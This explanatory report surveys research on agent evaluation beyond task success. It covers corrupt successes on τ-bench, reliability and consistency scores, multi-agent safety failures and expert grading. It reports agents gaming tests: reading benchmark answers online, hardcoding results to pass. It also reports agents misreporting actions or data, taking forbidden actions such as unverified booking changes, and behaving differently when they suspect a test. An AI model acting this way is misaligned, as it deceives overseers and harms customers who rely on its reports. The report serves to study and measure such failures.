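A developer who needs a single overall score can fit the component weights to success on some of their own tasks and test them on others. The weights should be used only for that kind of work. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised teams were the best choice for financial research but had half the single agent's success rate in PlanCraft, so weights that suit one job could lead the developer to pick the wrong system for another.

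## What the three components omit: rule-breaking, inconsistency and neglected checks

Combining scores for plan quality, adaptability and coordination cannot capture behaviour that none of them measures. An agent can plan well, recover from a broken tool and still change a customer's booking without checking who is asking. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the required result but breaks procedure. They tested three models on a customer-service benchmark and found that 27 to 78 percent of the successful runs were corrupt.

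### Correct results, broken rules

The benchmark, τ-bench, has agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Cao and colleagues, who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt every task four times. They scored the runs on four axes:

- **Utility:** did the agent complete the task, by the benchmark's own standard?
- **Efficiency:** how many turns, seconds, tokens and tool calls did it use, and were any calls unnecessary?
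- **Interaction quality:** did it respect the customer's wishes, answer every question, stay polite and protect personal data?
- **Procedural integrity:** did it follow the company's rules and give the customer accurate information?

The last axis has four checks, each of which compares two parts of the trajectory. The examples are invented.

| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a failure |
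|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the rules | Changes a booking without checking the customer's identity |
| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules and the rules themselves | Says a fare includes a free bag when it doesn't |
| Execution consistency | The actions it claims and the actions it took | Says it has sent a voucher but never sends one |
| Data faithfulness | The facts it states and the tools' replies | Quotes a price of $40 when the tool returned $60 |

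In all four cases the customer could still end up on the right flight, and the benchmark could count the run as a success. To exclude such runs, Cao and colleagues multiply the original result $U$, which is 1 or 0, by six checks that are also 1 or 0:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{\text{compliance}} \cdot I_{\text{policy}} \cdot I_{\text{execution}} \cdot I_{\text{data}} \cdot I_{\text{wishes}} \cdot I_{\text{questions}}$$

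The last two checks come from interaction quality. A single failed check turns a success into a failure.

GPT-5 judged each run from the rules, the expected solution and the whole transcript, and identified the turn in which each violation occurred. The last column below shows the share of successful runs that failed at least one check.

| | Success rate | Without corrupt successes | Corrupt share |
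|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Shop: Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Shop: Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline: GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline: Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline: Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral had a higher original success rate than Kimi on the retail tasks, but a lower one once corrupt successes were excluded. The models also broke rules in different ways. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was a forbidden action, Kimi's was a false statement about the rules, and Mistral's was false data, such as a wrong refund or invented flight details.

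Most of the flagged violations seem to be real. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95 percent of them. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's corrupt share on those tasks only from 27 to 25 percent. But the researchers don't report a similar check of the runs the judge passed, so the judge may have missed some violations. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and if it overlooked its own mistakes more often than other models', the results overstate its lead.

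The 27 to 78 percent is not a rate of dangerous behaviour, because an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight violations by severity instead:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Scoring by severity is more informative than a yes-or-no gate, but the score can still fail to distinguish frequent minor violations from rare serious ones. An agent scores 0.975 whether it commits a minor violation in 10 percent of runs or a serious one in 2.5 percent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

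None of the three components reliably detects corrupt success, in which an agent reaches its goal but breaks a rule along the way. A judge that grades only the initial plan won't notice a violation unless the agent planned it. An adaptability score could even reward a violation, because an agent that gets around a booking system's refusal to make a change has changed course and reached the goal.

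### Reading the logs

Rule-breaking is easier to find if someone reads the full record of the run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, and published the logs. They used a language model to search logs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts and errors, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Their main figures from this search cover only 1,634 of the runs, on three benchmarks.

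AssistantBench sets research tasks on the web. In eight documented cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in a research paper or in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results straight into their code to pass the tests.

There are only eight cases, but they show a gap in plan scores. "Find the benchmark's dataset and read the answer" is a clear, short and feasible plan. It might get full marks under Agent GPA's rubric, which rewards those qualities, unless the instructions forbid looking up answers.

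The logs also contain failures that count equally in a success rate. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number both score zero. In some runs, agents booked flights with the wrong card.

Agents that wrote tests, compared sources or otherwise verified their results were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and agents may have more opportunity to check their work on easier tasks. Still, none of the three components directly measures whether an agent checks its answer before submitting it.

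Some of the faults were in the tests. The official τ-bench software included an agent whose instructions contained real examples from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after paying for the runs and discarded the results. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents not to guess, so some models withheld correct but uncertain answers and scored lower on accuracy. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models by October 2026, too many for people to read without automated help.

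Models often identify their situation as a probable test, so their measured behaviour is a limited guide to how they behave in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Test awareness can also improve behaviour. In a tentative experiment by peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the test measured agents' behaviour.

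### Repeating the same task

An agent may complete a task today and fail the same task tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed and $T$ is the number of tasks, then

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Here are three invented agents that each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 30 of the 50 runs:

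| Agent | Successes per task | Success rate | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed every time | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 on six tasks, 0 of 5 on four | 60% | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 of 5 on three, 3 of 5 on five, 0 of 5 on two | 60% | 8 | 3 | 0.52 |
| C | 3 of 5 on every task | 60% | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |

For agent C, each task contributes $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. A programmer who can test the result and try again might prefer C, because C eventually completes every task. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should prefer A, because the airline can learn which four tasks to give to a person.

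A consistency score means little without the success rate, since an agent that always fails scores 1. The score also can't fall below $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the overall success rate. This minimum is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 10 or 90 percent of the time, but 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Using five runs per task inflates the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.20.

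Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Some of the difference may come from the formula, because a weak model that fails nearly every task is bound to score well on consistency.

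Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. This inconsistency would matter more to a bank that has to audit every step than to someone who wants ideas for a holiday.

Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The trend may not hold for other kinds of work, because the tests covered only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each.

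The robustness results show that an agent could score very well for handling faults and still be unreliable when nothing goes wrong, so measuring adaptability can't replace measuring consistency. Most of the models scored near the maximum when the researchers made tools fail, for example with timeouts, but their results still varied between identical runs. The models also differed widely in how well they handled reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

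The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Cao and colleagues' counts are consistent with testing on all 50 tasks, so faulty tasks may have affected their airline figures.

Their results do show the combined effect of inconsistency and rule-breaking. At the shop, GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of single runs, but it completed only 58 percent of tasks in all four attempts, and only 24 percent in all four without a violation.

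### Checks that nobody makes

In a team, each agent may do its own job properly while nobody checks the combined work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. The team's project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95 percent. That would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms, so the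 agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of sepsis patients caught was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested less often and found fewer problems. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*: people are less likely to act when others could act instead.

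The researchers then estimated how much of each set-up's advantage over the ordinary team came from testing, noticing and fixing. They compared average safety scores, allowing for differences between models, and then repeated the comparison with those three behaviours held constant. The advantage should be smaller in the second comparison if the behaviours explain it.

| Compared with the ordinary team | Advantage in points | With the three behaviours held constant | Share explained |
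|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the document, which set out the safety requirements. The document didn't lead to more testing, and the researchers think it made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

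Group chat helped somewhat with two of the models, but its average advantage was not statistically significant. Peer review between agents didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level.

The 84 percent figure may be too high because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a team's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another. All the models were Anthropic's.

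The comparison also assumes that the single agent chose correctly between safety and cost. That seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal. But the coders stayed within their assigned parts, which wasn't simply careless, because agents that change other people's work without permission can also be dangerous.

Most of the coordination scores described earlier would miss this failure. The manager had given every coder a clear role, so a judge that grades messages and plans, as in MultiAgentBench, might well give the team a good score. Collab-Overcooked counts correct requests and responses, but nobody on the sepsis team has to request the missing test. CoCoBench checks for collisions, ordering errors and waiting, all of which the team can avoid.

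TeamBench comes closest, since it measures how often verifiers approve bad work. But it gives one agent the job of checking, and the sepsis team's problem is that nobody has that job. CooperBench tests the combined program and would detect the harm if its tests covered safety, but it would record only that the task failed, not why.

More direct measures would be the share of runs in which any agent tests the finished product and the share of discovered problems that an agent tries to fix. A program could often calculate the first from the tool calls alone, but the second needs a judge, preferably one that doesn't know the outcome.

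### Experts grading finished work

All of these scores require someone to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. An expert who grades the finished work can also notice problems that nobody listed.

The research group Epoch AI did this with work from its own staff. Its October test gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the model's work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each.

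A score of 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would reject an employee's work of that standard or send it back. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models. The agent didn't question an odd result, a mistake it could make even with a sound plan and working tools.

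In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model can therefore lead a benchmark index and still produce work that an employer would send back. But expert grading is slow, and one organisation sets the standard. The October test also has only 11 tasks, so if they counted equally, a drop from 80 to 0 on one of them would lower a model's average by about 7 points. The total also doesn't show why a model fell short, so a developer would have to check the individual requirements and the logs to find out.
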